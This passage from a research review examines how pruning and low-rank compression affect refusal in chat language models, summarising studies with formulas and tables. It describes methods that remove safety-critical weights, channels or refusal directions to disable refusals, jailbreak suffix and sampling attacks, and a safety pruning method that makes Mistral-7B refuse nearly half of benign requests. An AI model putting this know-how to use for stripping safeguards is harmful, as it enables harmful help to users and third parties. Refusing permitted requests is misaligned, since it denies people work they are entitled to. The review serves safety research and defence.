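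The false acceptance rates are the best sign that pruning weakened refusal, because the paper doesn't compare refusal rates with those of the unpruned models. A refusal rate of 57% could be close to what Llama-2-7B-chat had before pruning or well below it. The paper also doesn't report refusals of benign prompts separately, although WildJailbreak contains many benign prompts that look like jailbreaks. If the figures for Llama come from the same prompts, the protection raised the refusal rate by 19 points and accuracy by 12, so the unpruned model would probably have given most of the added refusals too.

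The comparison with random pruning is more relevant to whether redundant-looking parts support refusal. Judging by the published ratios, the models refused 18% to 31% more often after Probe Pruning than after random pruning. If the low-scoring channels were mainly the ones that support refusal, removing them should have reduced refusals more than removing channels at random. But random pruning probably also does more damage to the rest of the model. Without a test of knowledge or math, we can't tell how much refusal each method lost for a given loss of capability.

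Toxicity scores are a poor measure of whether a reply is harmful. They come from Perspective API, which rates abusive language, so polite instructions for making a weapon can score low. Patel and colleagues add that the lower scores they saw at high pruning ratios may reflect flat, incoherent text rather than safer replies.

The protected version needed 10.3 billion operations per token to reach a 50% refusal rate on Llama, and ordinary Probe Pruning needed more. An unpruned model of this size uses roughly 13 billion, at two operations per weight. The team acknowledges that its count is approximate.

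An earlier safety evaluation, *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), tested quantization and two kinds of pruning that set weights to zero, either individually or in fixed patterns such as two in every four. It doesn't help fill these gaps because it didn't test removing whole units.

### Knowledge and instruction following in pruned Llama 3.2

Martra compared several abilities as he removed channels, but he didn't measure refusal. He pruned the MLPs of the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, removing the same share of channels from every layer and leaving attention unchanged, with no healing. In a smaller test he did the same to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. IFEval checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions about its form. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

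| Model | Channels removed | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, base | 0% | 0.311 | 0.066 | 0.104 | 11.6 |
| 1B, base | 40% | 0.269 | 0.021 | 0.152 | 56.3 |
| 1B, base | 60% | 0.255 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 323 |
| 3B, base | 0% | 0.561 | 0.268 | 0.094 | 9.3 |
| 3B, base | 10% | 0.433 | 0.142 | 0.131 | 11.9 |
| 3B, base | 60% | 0.259 | 0.023 | 0.133 | 162 |
| 1B, instruct | 0% | 0.456 | 0.339 | 0.364 | – |
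| 1B, instruct | 40% | 0.261 | 0.017 | 0.146 | – |
| 1B, instruct | 60% | 0.246 | 0.019 | 0.137 | – |

In the base models, pruning lowered knowledge and math scores but raised IFEval scores. The contrast is clearest in the 3B model, whose scores started high enough to fall. With 10% of its channels removed, it kept 59% of its MMLU score, after correction for guessing, and 53% of its math score, while its IFEval score rose by 39%. Martra concludes that width pruning removes stored knowledge but preserves or even improves instruction following.

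The improvement probably isn't real. Base models follow few instructions to begin with, and these two passed only about one check in ten. With 60% of its channels removed, the 1B model had a perplexity 28 times the original, yet its IFEval score was still above where it started. A model that predicts text this badly is unlikely to have become better at following instructions. A damaged model can pass some of the checks, such as a ban on commas, by accident. Martra makes a similar point about TruthfulQA, where one version of the score rose as the models got worse, most likely because their answer probabilities became flatter.

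The instruct model is more relevant to refusal because it has had safety training. Removing 40% of its channels lowered its IFEval score from 0.364 to 0.146, almost exactly the base model's score after the same pruning. Martra suggests that his scoring method removes the channels in which instruction tuning stored its changes. If that were right, pruning should remove refusals too, since they come from the same stage of training.

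A simpler explanation, that the cut damaged most of the model's abilities, fits the numbers equally well. The same cut left the instruct model with about 5% of its math score, and about 5% of its MMLU score after correction for guessing. Knowledge and math therefore fell even further than instruction following, so the result doesn't show that instruction tuning is unusually fragile. Martra reports that scores on TruthfulQA and MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, did not fall. A lighter cut that left the model able to do some math would be a better test, but the published results for this model cover only cuts of 40% and 60%.

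The scoring method also matters a great deal. Martra compared four methods that score channels from the weights alone, removing 10% of the 1B base model's channels with each. Perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, rose from 5.4 to 17.9 with peak-to-peak magnitude and to between 407 and 1,523 with the other three. Any effect on refusal could vary just as widely, so results from one method shouldn't be generalized to all width pruning.

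### Pruning before or after safety training

The studies above that measure refusal remove parts of a finished chat model, as people do when they download a model and shrink it. Pruning can then destroy refusals that the model already has, as layer removal did in the four small models that Dhoka and colleagues tested. Developers who release families of small models often prune a base model first, which has few trained refusals to lose, and then train the smaller model to refuse.

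According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the models by structured pruning of Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, followed by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the next-token probabilities of larger ones. Several rounds of fine-tuning and preference optimization came only after distillation. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, confirms this order and lists up to 9 trillion tokens of pre-training data.

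Meta doesn't say which units it removed from Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama-3.2-1B, but it must have cut both depth and width. The 8B model has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 entries and 14,336 MLP channels per layer, while the 1B model has 16, 2,048 and 8,192. The instruct version that Martra and Dhoka and colleagues pruned had therefore already lost much of its original structure. It may have less redundancy left than a model trained at full size, which is one reason to be careful about applying their results to other models.

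NVIDIA built its Minitron models in the same order. Sreenivas and colleagues pruned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B and retrained them by distillation on 94 billion and 380 billion tokens, respectively. They then fine-tuned the models on math, code and instructions, and ran two rounds of preference optimization. The healing runs of Dhoka and colleagues used far less data, at most 4.48 million tokens.

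This work compares depth and width pruning in two models of 4.5 billion parameters each, both made from Llama 3.1 8B. One lost 16 of its 32 layers. The other kept all its layers but lost a quarter of its embedding channels and 36% of its MLP channels.

| Test | Half the layers removed | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before instruction tuning | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K, after instruction tuning | 71.1 | 79.8 |
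| IFEval, after instruction tuning | 66.8 | 79.5 |
| MMLU, after instruction tuning | 61.2 | 59.9 |

The width-pruned model did better on most tests, which fits the advice in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) to prefer width pruning for models of up to 15 billion parameters. The gap in math shrank from 24 points to 9 after instruction tuning (the test format also changed), so later training may repair much of the damage from pruning. The same could be true of refusal, but none of the tests reported for the tuned models measures it. The two models have the same parent, size and later training, so comparing their refusals of harmful and benign prompts would be a simple way to separate the effects of depth and width pruning.

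*Minitron-SSM* (2025) describes a pruned 4-billion-parameter base model that learned to chat partly by matching a larger chat model's output probabilities. The smaller model could learn the larger model's refusals at this step, but only if the training prompts included some that the larger model would refuse.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) prunes a chat model. NVIDIA first trained a 12-billion-parameter model on a mix that included harmful and benign prompts, with replies that separate guard models had checked for safety. It then removed six of the 62 layers, narrowed the residual stream and the MLPs, and retrained the result by distillation, followed by preference optimization and reinforcement learning. A refusal rate for the finished model would therefore combine what survived pruning, what distillation restored and what the last stages added or weakened.

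Those last stages can strengthen or weaken a model's abilities. In the same pipeline, one round of reinforcement learning improved instruction following but lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, until further distillation restored them. A developer who measured refusal only once, either right after pruning or at the end, couldn't tell which step had changed it.

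## Do some weights serve refusal but not capability?

Removing certain small sets of weights from safety-trained chat models ends most refusals but preserves much of the models' benchmark accuracy. Researchers found these sets by searching for them, which ordinary compression doesn't do. In the closest test of ordinary pruning, researchers removed half the weights from two chat models, choosing which to remove by scores computed on text without refusals. The pruned models still refused plain harmful requests about as often as before, but attacks succeeded more often.

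### Why calibration could cost a model its refusals

General calibration text contains few requests that a chat model would refuse, so a weight that matters only for refusal gets a low importance score on it. If a model has enough such weights, a method that removes the lowest-scoring weights will remove them early, and general benchmark results will barely change.

This argument requires that some weights serve refusal but not capability. Those weights must also score near the bottom on general text, because a compressor that cuts a fifth of a model removes only the lowest-scoring fifth. The remaining weights must also be unable to produce a refusal on their own. Most of the research addresses only whether the refusal weights exist.

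### How to find weights that matter only for refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, in which they looked for weights that serve refusal but not capability in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. They scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. They call these weights neurons, but each is a single entry in a weight matrix, so removing them is unstructured pruning.

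One of their scores, SNIP, starts from the loss L = −log p(reply | prompt), which is low when the model considers the reply likely. For a weight w,

SNIP score = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

The product estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.1, so zeroing it would change the loss by roughly 0.1. The other score comes from Wanda, a widely used pruning method that needs no gradients:

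Wanda score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight that carries input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the tokens of the replies. Large weights on strongly active inputs score high.

Many weights with a high score on refusals help the model write any reply at all. To leave these in place, Wei and colleagues removed only the set difference

S(p, q) = (top q% by safety score) − (top p% by capability score)

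The method selected weights separately within each row of each matrix. With p and q both set to 5, it selected those in the top 5% for refusal but not in the top 5% for ordinary answers, which came to 2.41% of the weights. About half of the top refusal weights were therefore also top weights for ordinary answers, and the method left that half in place.

### What happens without these weights

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat. An attack succeeds if the reply contains no refusal phrase. The suffix attack adds a string of characters, found by automated search, to the end of the request. In the sampling attack, the model generates five replies with more random word choices, and the attack succeeds if any of them contains no refusal phrase. Accuracy is the average over six tests, including BoolQ and HellaSwag. Three of the tests have two options per question and three have four, so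 guessing would score about 0.375. The last column corrects accuracy for guessing.

| Removed from the model | ASR, normal use | ASR, suffix attack | ASR, sampling attack | Accuracy | Accuracy kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | – | 0.58 | 100% |
| 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 100% |
| 2.10% of weights | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 66% |
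| Six ranks per matrix | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 100% |

Removing less than 3% of the weights brought the attack success rate close to 1, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Refusal fell much further than accuracy, but the model with the highest attack success rate still lost about a third of its above-chance accuracy, although Wei and colleagues describe capability as largely unaffected.

Removing 0.86% of the weights didn't change accuracy, and the model still refused 94% of harmful requests in normal use, but the suffix attack worked almost every time. Chhabra and Khalili ran the same kinds of attack on an unpruned Llama-2-7B-chat, where suffixes succeeded 9% of the time and sampling 27%. A model can therefore lose most of its resistance to attacks while still refusing nearly all plain harmful requests.

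All six accuracy tests are multiple-choice, while the ASR comes from phrase matching on written replies. This difference in scoring could explain some of the gap between refusal and accuracy.

### The same search at the level of ranks

The last row of the table is the only one of these results that concerns low-rank structure. It comes from a method that removes directions from a matrix's output. Wei and colleagues took the inputs X that a weight matrix W receives while the model generates a set of replies, and applied singular value decomposition to the product WX. The leading vectors, collected in a matrix U, are the directions in which W's output is largest on those replies. The projection Π = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along these directions.

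Let Πₛ be the projection computed from refusals and Πᵤ the one computed from ordinary answers. The part to remove is

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

and the new matrix is W − ΔW. Reading from the right, Πₛ W is the part of the matrix that writes along the main refusal directions, and (I − Πᵤ) takes out whatever also lies along the main directions for ordinary answers. If a refusal direction had a component of 0.6 along an ordinary direction and 0.8 perpendicular to it, only the perpendicular part would go.

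Removing six refusal directions while protecting 96 ordinary ones gave an attack success rate of 0.71 in normal use, with accuracy at 0.58. This is stronger evidence than the weight-level result that refusal and capability are separate, because measured accuracy did not fall.

Refusal was harder to separate from capability in Llama-2-13B-chat. Rank removals that kept accuracy between 0.60 and 0.62 gave an attack success rate (ASR) between 0.30 and 0.41 in normal use. One that raised the ASR to 0.91 lowered accuracy to 0.52. Removing individual weights worked better. With 1.72% of them removed, the ASR was 0.96 and accuracy was 0.54.

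### Many safety weights also serve capability

Wei and colleagues had to spare the weights that also serve capability. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without sparing any, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing altogether, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing the single strongest refusal direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. They add that such a model has trouble writing grammatical text, so its lack of refusals is weak evidence that it is willing to help with harmful requests.

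The overlap between safety and capability is smaller in the MLPs than in attention. To measure it, the team took the top 5% of weights by each score and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. This ratio, the Jaccard index, was lower in MLP matrices. So was the similarity between the 100 main output directions for refusals and the 100 for ordinary answers:

similarity = ‖UᵤᵀUₛ‖² / 100

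This measure is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when they span the same space. The result fits the experiment by Zong and colleagues, in which copying MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying attention weights.

Attention heads that respond to harm were a poor guide to the weights that matter for refusal. Wei and colleagues removed between 10 and 300 of the heads whose outputs best separated harmful from harmless instructions. At any given level of model accuracy, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) less than removing the set difference did. Even the worst head separated the instructions with 78% accuracy, so the test does little to narrow down which heads matter for refusal.

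### Why a targeted search is not a test of compression

The set difference would include many weights that a compressor keeps. With p at 5, it spares only the top 5% of each row by capability score, so a weight that ranks above 90% of its row on ordinary answers can still be removed. A compressor that cuts 20% of the weights removes only the lowest-ranked fifth. Predicting its effect on refusal would require knowing how many of the safety-critical weights are in that fifth. If they were spread evenly over the ranking, the compressor would remove a fifth of them, the same share as of weights overall.

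Wanda scores make it harder for a weight to rank high on refusals and at the bottom on other text, because both scores use the same weight magnitude, |W_ij|, and can differ only in the size of the input activations. A large weight would rank at the bottom on other text only if its input activations there were close to zero.

Wei and colleagues also tried many combinations of p and q and reported those that destroyed the most refusal with the least loss of accuracy. This is a reasonable way to test whether refusal and capability can be separated, but it makes the result a worst case, since someone compressing a model would remove the same weights only by accident.

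Structured pruning can't remove scattered weights individually. Each MLP channel in Llama-2-7B has 12,288 weights, so if the safety-critical 2.41% were spread evenly, a channel would contain about 300 of them and 12,000 others. The number may vary a lot between channels, but no width-pruning method could delete all the safety-critical weights without deleting many others.

The rank experiment differs from compression in a similar way. It removes a few of the directions in which a weight matrix's output is strongest when the model refuses, but leaves the matrix at full size. Low-rank compression discards the weakest directions, thousands at a time.

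### Pruning with and without refusals in the calibration data

Calibrating on refusals seems to protect them. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest safety scores from Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack success rate in normal use stayed near zero with up to 55% of the weights gone, and the sampling attack worked slightly less often. In the 13B model, removing weights by SNIP score also brought this small gain, but removing them by Wanda score made the model easier to attack. Random removal did far more damage. Taking out 10% of the 7B model's weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and clearly weakened safety.

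If the calibration argument is right, the same amount of pruning should harm refusal more when the calibration data contains no refusals. Chhabra and Khalili tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used Wanda to remove half of the weights, calibrating once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions with anything related to safety filtered out. On Llama-2, they also tried magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and needs no calibration data.

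The table gives their results on 100 harmful prompts. The cosine column is the cosine similarity between each pruned model's refusal direction and the original model's, and accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests.

| Model and pruning | ASR, plain requests | ASR, suffix attack | Cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unpruned | 16% | 9% | – | – |
| Llama-2, calibrated on refusals | 17% | 13% | 0.35 | 59.5% |
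| Llama-2, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 0.54 | 61.2% |
| Llama-2, magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | 0.34 | 53.6% |
| Llama-3, unpruned | 1% | 1% | – | – |
| Llama-3, calibrated on refusals | 1% | 4% | 0.73 | 61.4% |
| Llama-3, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | 0.90 | 61.7% |

The results for plain requests count against the strong form of the argument. Pruning removed half of each model according to data without a single refusal, and the ASR rose by 1 point in Llama-2 and 3 points in Llama-3. With 100 prompts, differences this small could be chance. If refusal depended on weights that look useless on ordinary text, it should have collapsed. (The requests to Llama-2 lacked its system prompt and chat format, which may be why the unpruned model already failed on 16%.)

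The results under the suffix attack fit a weaker form of the argument. Calibrating on ordinary instructions raised the ASR by 15 points in Llama-2 and 12 in Llama-3, while calibrating on refusals limited the rise to 4 and 3 points. This protection lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in Llama-2 and 0.3 in Llama-3. The protection may be smaller on other kinds of request, because the calibration refusals and the test prompts came from the same collection, AdvBench.

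Magnitude pruning damaged both plain refusals and accuracy the most in Llama-2. It uses no data, so the cause can't be calibration text that lacks refusals. A crude method seems to weaken refusal along with capability, and some of the 60% may be garbled text that phrase matching counted as compliance.

This test used unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights and usually does less damage than structured pruning at the same ratio. Repeating it with a method that deletes channels or layers, once with refusals in the calibration data and once without, would test whether the argument also holds for structured pruning.

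### Did pruning move the refusal direction?

All the compressed models still had a single refusal direction. Removing it made them answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili report that the direction in quantized models was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but that in pruned models it was often very different. They conclude that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

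Their own results fit this explanation poorly. In both models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions, yet the ASR was equal or lower. If a larger shift meant less safety, the ASR should have been higher.

The low cosines may also come partly from how the method selects a direction, because it keeps the best of many candidates from different layers and token positions. In every pruned model with a cosine below 0.9, the best candidate came from a different layer or token position than in the original. In Llama-2, for example, the position moved from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from last. Two directions from different layers or positions in the same unpruned model might differ just as much. The layer and position stayed the same in only one pruned model, Llama-3 calibrated on ordinary instructions, and its cosine was 0.90.

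The original direction is still useful for repair. Chhabra and Khalili changed the weights of one layer in each pruned model so that the layer writes more strongly along that direction. In Llama-2 pruned with ordinary instructions as calibration data, this cut the success rate of the suffix attack by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points on any test. They didn't report whether the repaired models also refused benign requests more often, an obvious risk of strengthening a refusal direction.

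### Protecting the weights does not protect refusal during healing

A model could lose refusals in the fine-tuning that follows compression, even if compression spared every safety-critical weight. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an unpruned Llama-2-7B-chat on a few harmless instructions while freezing some of the top safety weights. The table gives the ASR in normal use.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
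|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped when training was very short, but with 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the weights lowered the attack success rate only from 0.94 to 0.89. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the safety weights, which stay in place but no longer determine the reply.

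This seems to contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which freezing a block of middle layers almost stopped the loss of refusal. Their fine-tuning did much less damage, an average rise of 25.5 points compared with 94 here, so freezing may work only against milder training. Including refusals in the healing data, as Dhoka and colleagues did, looks more reliable than protecting particular weights.

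### Weights that support harmful answers

The calibration argument also applies to the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer. Ordinary text doesn't use them either, so calibrating on it gives no more reason to keep them than to keep the weights for refusal. Losing them could make a model refuse more often, or leave it unable to give a usable answer when it doesn't refuse.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) give evidence that such weights exist. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They scored each weight with a version of SNIP that keeps the sign of w · ∂L/∂w. A negative score means that zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. They took the weights with the most negative scores,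 excluded those important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even when the researchers began the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer. Most general abilities changed little, and instruction following dropped the most. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have the same effect.

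The pruned models also refused more, including some benign requests such as questions about financial advice. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal. But extra refusals don't account for the whole effect. When the team also disabled refusal, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Removing weights that support refusal, by contrast, left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Counting non-refusals after compression therefore doesn't measure how much harmful help a model still gives.

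This separation appeared mainly in safety-trained models. Across training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, it became clear only after preference optimization began. Before that stage, most of the apparent separation disappeared when the team disabled refusal. The same method didn't separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so it doesn't produce a separation for everything it targets.

### Pruning to make a model refuse more

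Some researchers use pruning as a safety measure. The method of Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, computes Wanda scores on unsafe and safe replies and divides one by the other:

importance = unsafe score / (safe score + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It repeatedly prunes a tenth of the weights in one component, such as a single attention matrix, and stops when 3% of the model is gone. The version below searches over several possible orders of pruning. MT-Bench grades written answers, and higher is better.

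| Model | Unsafe replies, before and after | Benign requests refused, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8%, 1.17% | 22.7%, 46.0% | 8.07, 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2%, 4.33% | 17.7%, 25.3% | 8.78, 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8%, 3.83% | 16.3%, 24.3% | 8.90, 8.06 |

Unsafe replies became rare in all three models, but over-refusal rose and the quality of ordinary answers fell. The pruned Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the benign requests. Its refusal rate rose more for harmful requests, from 55.7% to 93.2%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 33 to 47 points.

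The location of the removed weights mattered as much as their number. When Si and colleagues removed 3% evenly from all components in one step, Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score fell to 2.70 and 11.2% of its replies were still unsafe. The gradual search removed weights only from the matrices that produce the attention output and from the second matrix of the MLPs. Two pruning runs of equal size can therefore leave a model with very different refusal rates, depending on the criterion used to score the weights.

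### Training refusal to depend on more of the network

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer could try to spread it across more weights before compressing the model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained four chat models to refuse while parts of their refusal mechanism were missing. Their attack zeroes "neurons", which they define as columns of the gate and up matrices in the MLP. Zeroing a column in either matrix disables a whole channel, so the attack is closer to structured pruning than removing single weights is.

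The new training method uses an earlier attack, TwinBreak, to find the channels that matter for refusal. TwinBreak feeds the model pairs of nearly identical prompts, one malicious and one benign, and zeroes the 1% of channels whose activity differs most between the two. It repeats this for five rounds. The training method then switches off these channels in stages, most important first, and uses preference optimization to restore refusals after each stage. At the end, it switches all the channels back on.

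The table shows StrongREJECT scores, where 0 means a refusal or a useless reply and 1 means a fully useful harmful answer. For TwinBreak, each prompt's score is its highest across all rounds. The "before" figures are for the original chat models under attack.

| Model | TwinBreak, 5 rounds, before and after | TwinBreak, 15 rounds, after | Refusal direction removed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
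| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80, 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81, 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74, 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57, 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79, 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70, 0.09 |

The "before" scores show that removing a few percent of well-chosen columns is enough to make a chat model give useful harmful answers. StrongREJECT gives nonsense a low score, so these scores can't come from garbled text. After the training, there was much less for the same attack to remove. The models were also harder to attack by removing the refusal direction, even though the training hadn't targeted that attack.

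A comparison on Gemma separates the effect of switching off columns during training from the effect of extra refusal training. The attention-head experiment by Huang and colleagues lacked this control. Preference optimization with every column left on lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52. Training on the same data gave 0.50 with random columns switched off and 0.23 with the columns linked to refusal switched off. Most of the reduction therefore came from switching off the refusal-linked columns during training.

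The side effects were small. Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% on 100 benign XSTest prompts, though the training data had included other benign prompts from the same test. Most benchmark scores moved by less than 4 points, but TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested attacks on these models, not compression. The 15-round attack, which zeroes about 15% of the columns, comes closest to the amount a width pruner removes. The low scores under that attack are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model missing that many columns may give useless answers to harmful requests only because it no longer writes well. One could test whether the training also protects refusal during compression by running an ordinary width pruner on the original and retrained models, then measuring refusals, over-refusal and written answers to harmless questions.

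## What does low-rank factorization do to refusal?

Low-rank factorization could remove a signal that a model needs to refuse, even when its own error measure shows almost no loss. Nobody seems to have published refusal rates for a chat model compressed this way, so how often this happens is unknown. In the closest study, compressed base models output more personal data in two of three settings, but lost refusals explain only part of the increase.

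### How truncated SVD works

Written out, the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a weight matrix W is this sum of patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern k has an input direction v_k, an output direction u_k and a singular value σ_k. The input directions are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For an input vector x, pattern k outputs u_k multiplied by σ_k and by the component of x along v_k. Truncated SVD keeps only the r patterns with the largest singular values.

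Keeping the r largest singular values of W and deleting the rest gives a rank-r matrix with the smallest possible sum of squared differences from the entries of W. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values.

A matrix with singular values 10, 5 and 1 has a squared norm (the sum of its squared entries) of 100 + 25 + 1 = 126. Cutting it to rank 2 removes the component with singular value 1 and loses 1/126 of this total, or 0.8%. But an input along v₃, the right singular vector of that component, now produces no output, so any signal the component carried is lost. If later layers used that signal to detect harmful requests, the model might stop refusing them even though the reported error was below 1%.

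The example shows how factorization could remove refusal without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that refusal in real models depends on weak patterns. The first pattern multiplies its input by 10 and the third by 1, so an input has to be ten times as large along v₃ as along v₁ to change the output by the same amount. A weak pattern can matter for refusal only if the inputs along it are large or later layers respond strongly to small outputs.

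### Why ASVD and SVD-LLM weight the error by activations

Plain truncation works badly on language models. When Wang and colleagues used it to remove 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.68 to 20,061. Truncation minimizes the error in the weights, which counts every input direction equally, but the activations a matrix receives as input are much larger along some directions than others. A small error in the weights can therefore cause a large error in the output.

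ASVD, an earlier method, multiplies each input channel of the matrix by that channel's average absolute activation, runs the decomposition, and then undoes the scaling. This lowered the perplexity in the same test to 11.14. However, deleting a smaller singular value can still cause a larger error. In an example by Wang and colleagues, deleting a singular value of 0.1 causes an output error of 1.1, while deleting one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

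SVD-LLM removes this mismatch. It collects the activations X that calibration text produces and looks for the low-rank matrix W′ that minimizes

‖WX − W′X‖

The method finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, decomposes WS instead of W, truncates the result and multiplies it by S⁻¹. Deleting a singular value then increases the squared output error by exactly the square of that value, so deleting the smallest values always adds the least error. Perplexity in the same test was 7.94.

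Weighting by activations makes the choice of calibration text important. If the inputs to the small matrix vary independently along its three input directions, each weighted singular value is the original value times the typical size of the activations along its corresponding direction.

| Calibration text | Activation sizes | Weighted singular values | Pattern deleted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
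| None (plain SVD) | – | 10, 5, 1 | Third | 0.8% |
| Ordinary text | 1, 1, 0.1 | 10, 5, 0.1 | Third | 0.008% |
| Text with many refusals | 1, 1, 8 | 10, 5, 8 | Second | 13% |

If ordinary text hardly uses the third pattern, weighting makes the estimated error from deleting it a hundred times smaller. If the calibration text includes many refusals that use this pattern, the method keeps it and deletes the second pattern instead.

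A third family of methods, including FWSVD, also takes the model's loss into account. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, write the objective as

‖G^½ (W − W′) A^½‖²

Here A is computed from the activations, and G from how strongly the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output. If G is the identity matrix, this is SVD-LLM's objective. Including G can protect a weak signal that has a large effect on the next token, but only if the signal affects the loss on the calibration text.

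The calibration text rarely contains refusals. Wang and colleagues calibrated on 256 samples from WikiText-2, and other teams often do the same so that their results are comparable. *SigmaScale* (2026), which introduces another SVD method, calls WikiText a subpar choice and uses it mainly for comparability. *LSSF* (2026) instead minimizes the same kind of output error on harmful requests paired with safe replies, to find the part of each matrix that safety depends on.

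Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five SVD methods in *LowRankArena*. Their results suggest that compression does somewhat less damage to performance on the calibration text than on other text. They compressed the base model Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 80% of the parameters in the compressed matrices, and calibrated every method in the table on WikiText-2. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 0.357.

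| Method | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 web text | Accuracy | Accuracy kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 6.2 | 9.1 | 0.716 | 100% |
| MoDeGPT | 9.0 | 17.7 | 0.590 | 65% |
| Basis Sharing | 15.6 | 54.4 | 0.561 | 57% |
| SVD-LLM | 14.8 | 80.9 | 0.516 | 44% |
| ASVD | 2,011 | 1,282 | 0.353 | −1% |

With SVD-LLM, perplexity rose to 2.4 times its original value on WikiText-2 but to 8.9 times on C4. Perplexity also rose more on C4 than on WikiText-2 with MoDeGPT and Basis Sharing. Harmful requests and refusals resemble Wikipedia articles even less than web pages do, so compression might degrade the model more on them, though nobody has measured this. Calibrating SVD-LLM on C4 instead of WikiText-2 only changed its overall retention score from 0.52 to 0.50, but that score combines several measures, so gains on web text could have offset losses elsewhere.

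### Personal data in compressed base models

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) is the most direct study of how factorization affects safety. In it, Asante, Chowdhury and Li compressed LLaMA-2 13B Base with plain SVD, FWSVD and BASEL, a method they describe as semantically guided. They compressed Qwen-2.5 7B with plain SVD only, and ran fewer tests on it.

They set the amount of compression by k, the percentage of the sum of all singular values that they kept, which differs from the percentage of parameters kept. If the singular values of a square matrix fell in a straight line to zero, k = 70 would keep 45% of the values and store 90% as many numbers as the original matrix, and k = 50 would keep 29% of the values and store 59% as many numbers. This makes the cuts hard to compare with those in other studies.

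In the personal data test, details such as names, phone numbers and social security numbers appear in the conversation, and a later prompt asks the model for them. Before that prompt, the model sees no examples in the zero-shot setting, examples of refusing such requests in the protected setting, and examples of answering them in the attack setting. Each cell gives the refusal rate and then the leakage rate.

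| Version of LLaMA-2 13B Base | Zero-shot | Protected | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2.4%, 5.7% | 49.3%, 3.3% | 32.9%, 33.5% |
| SVD, k = 70 | 0.0%, 47.3% | 49.0%, 23.6% | 43.5%, 31.5% |
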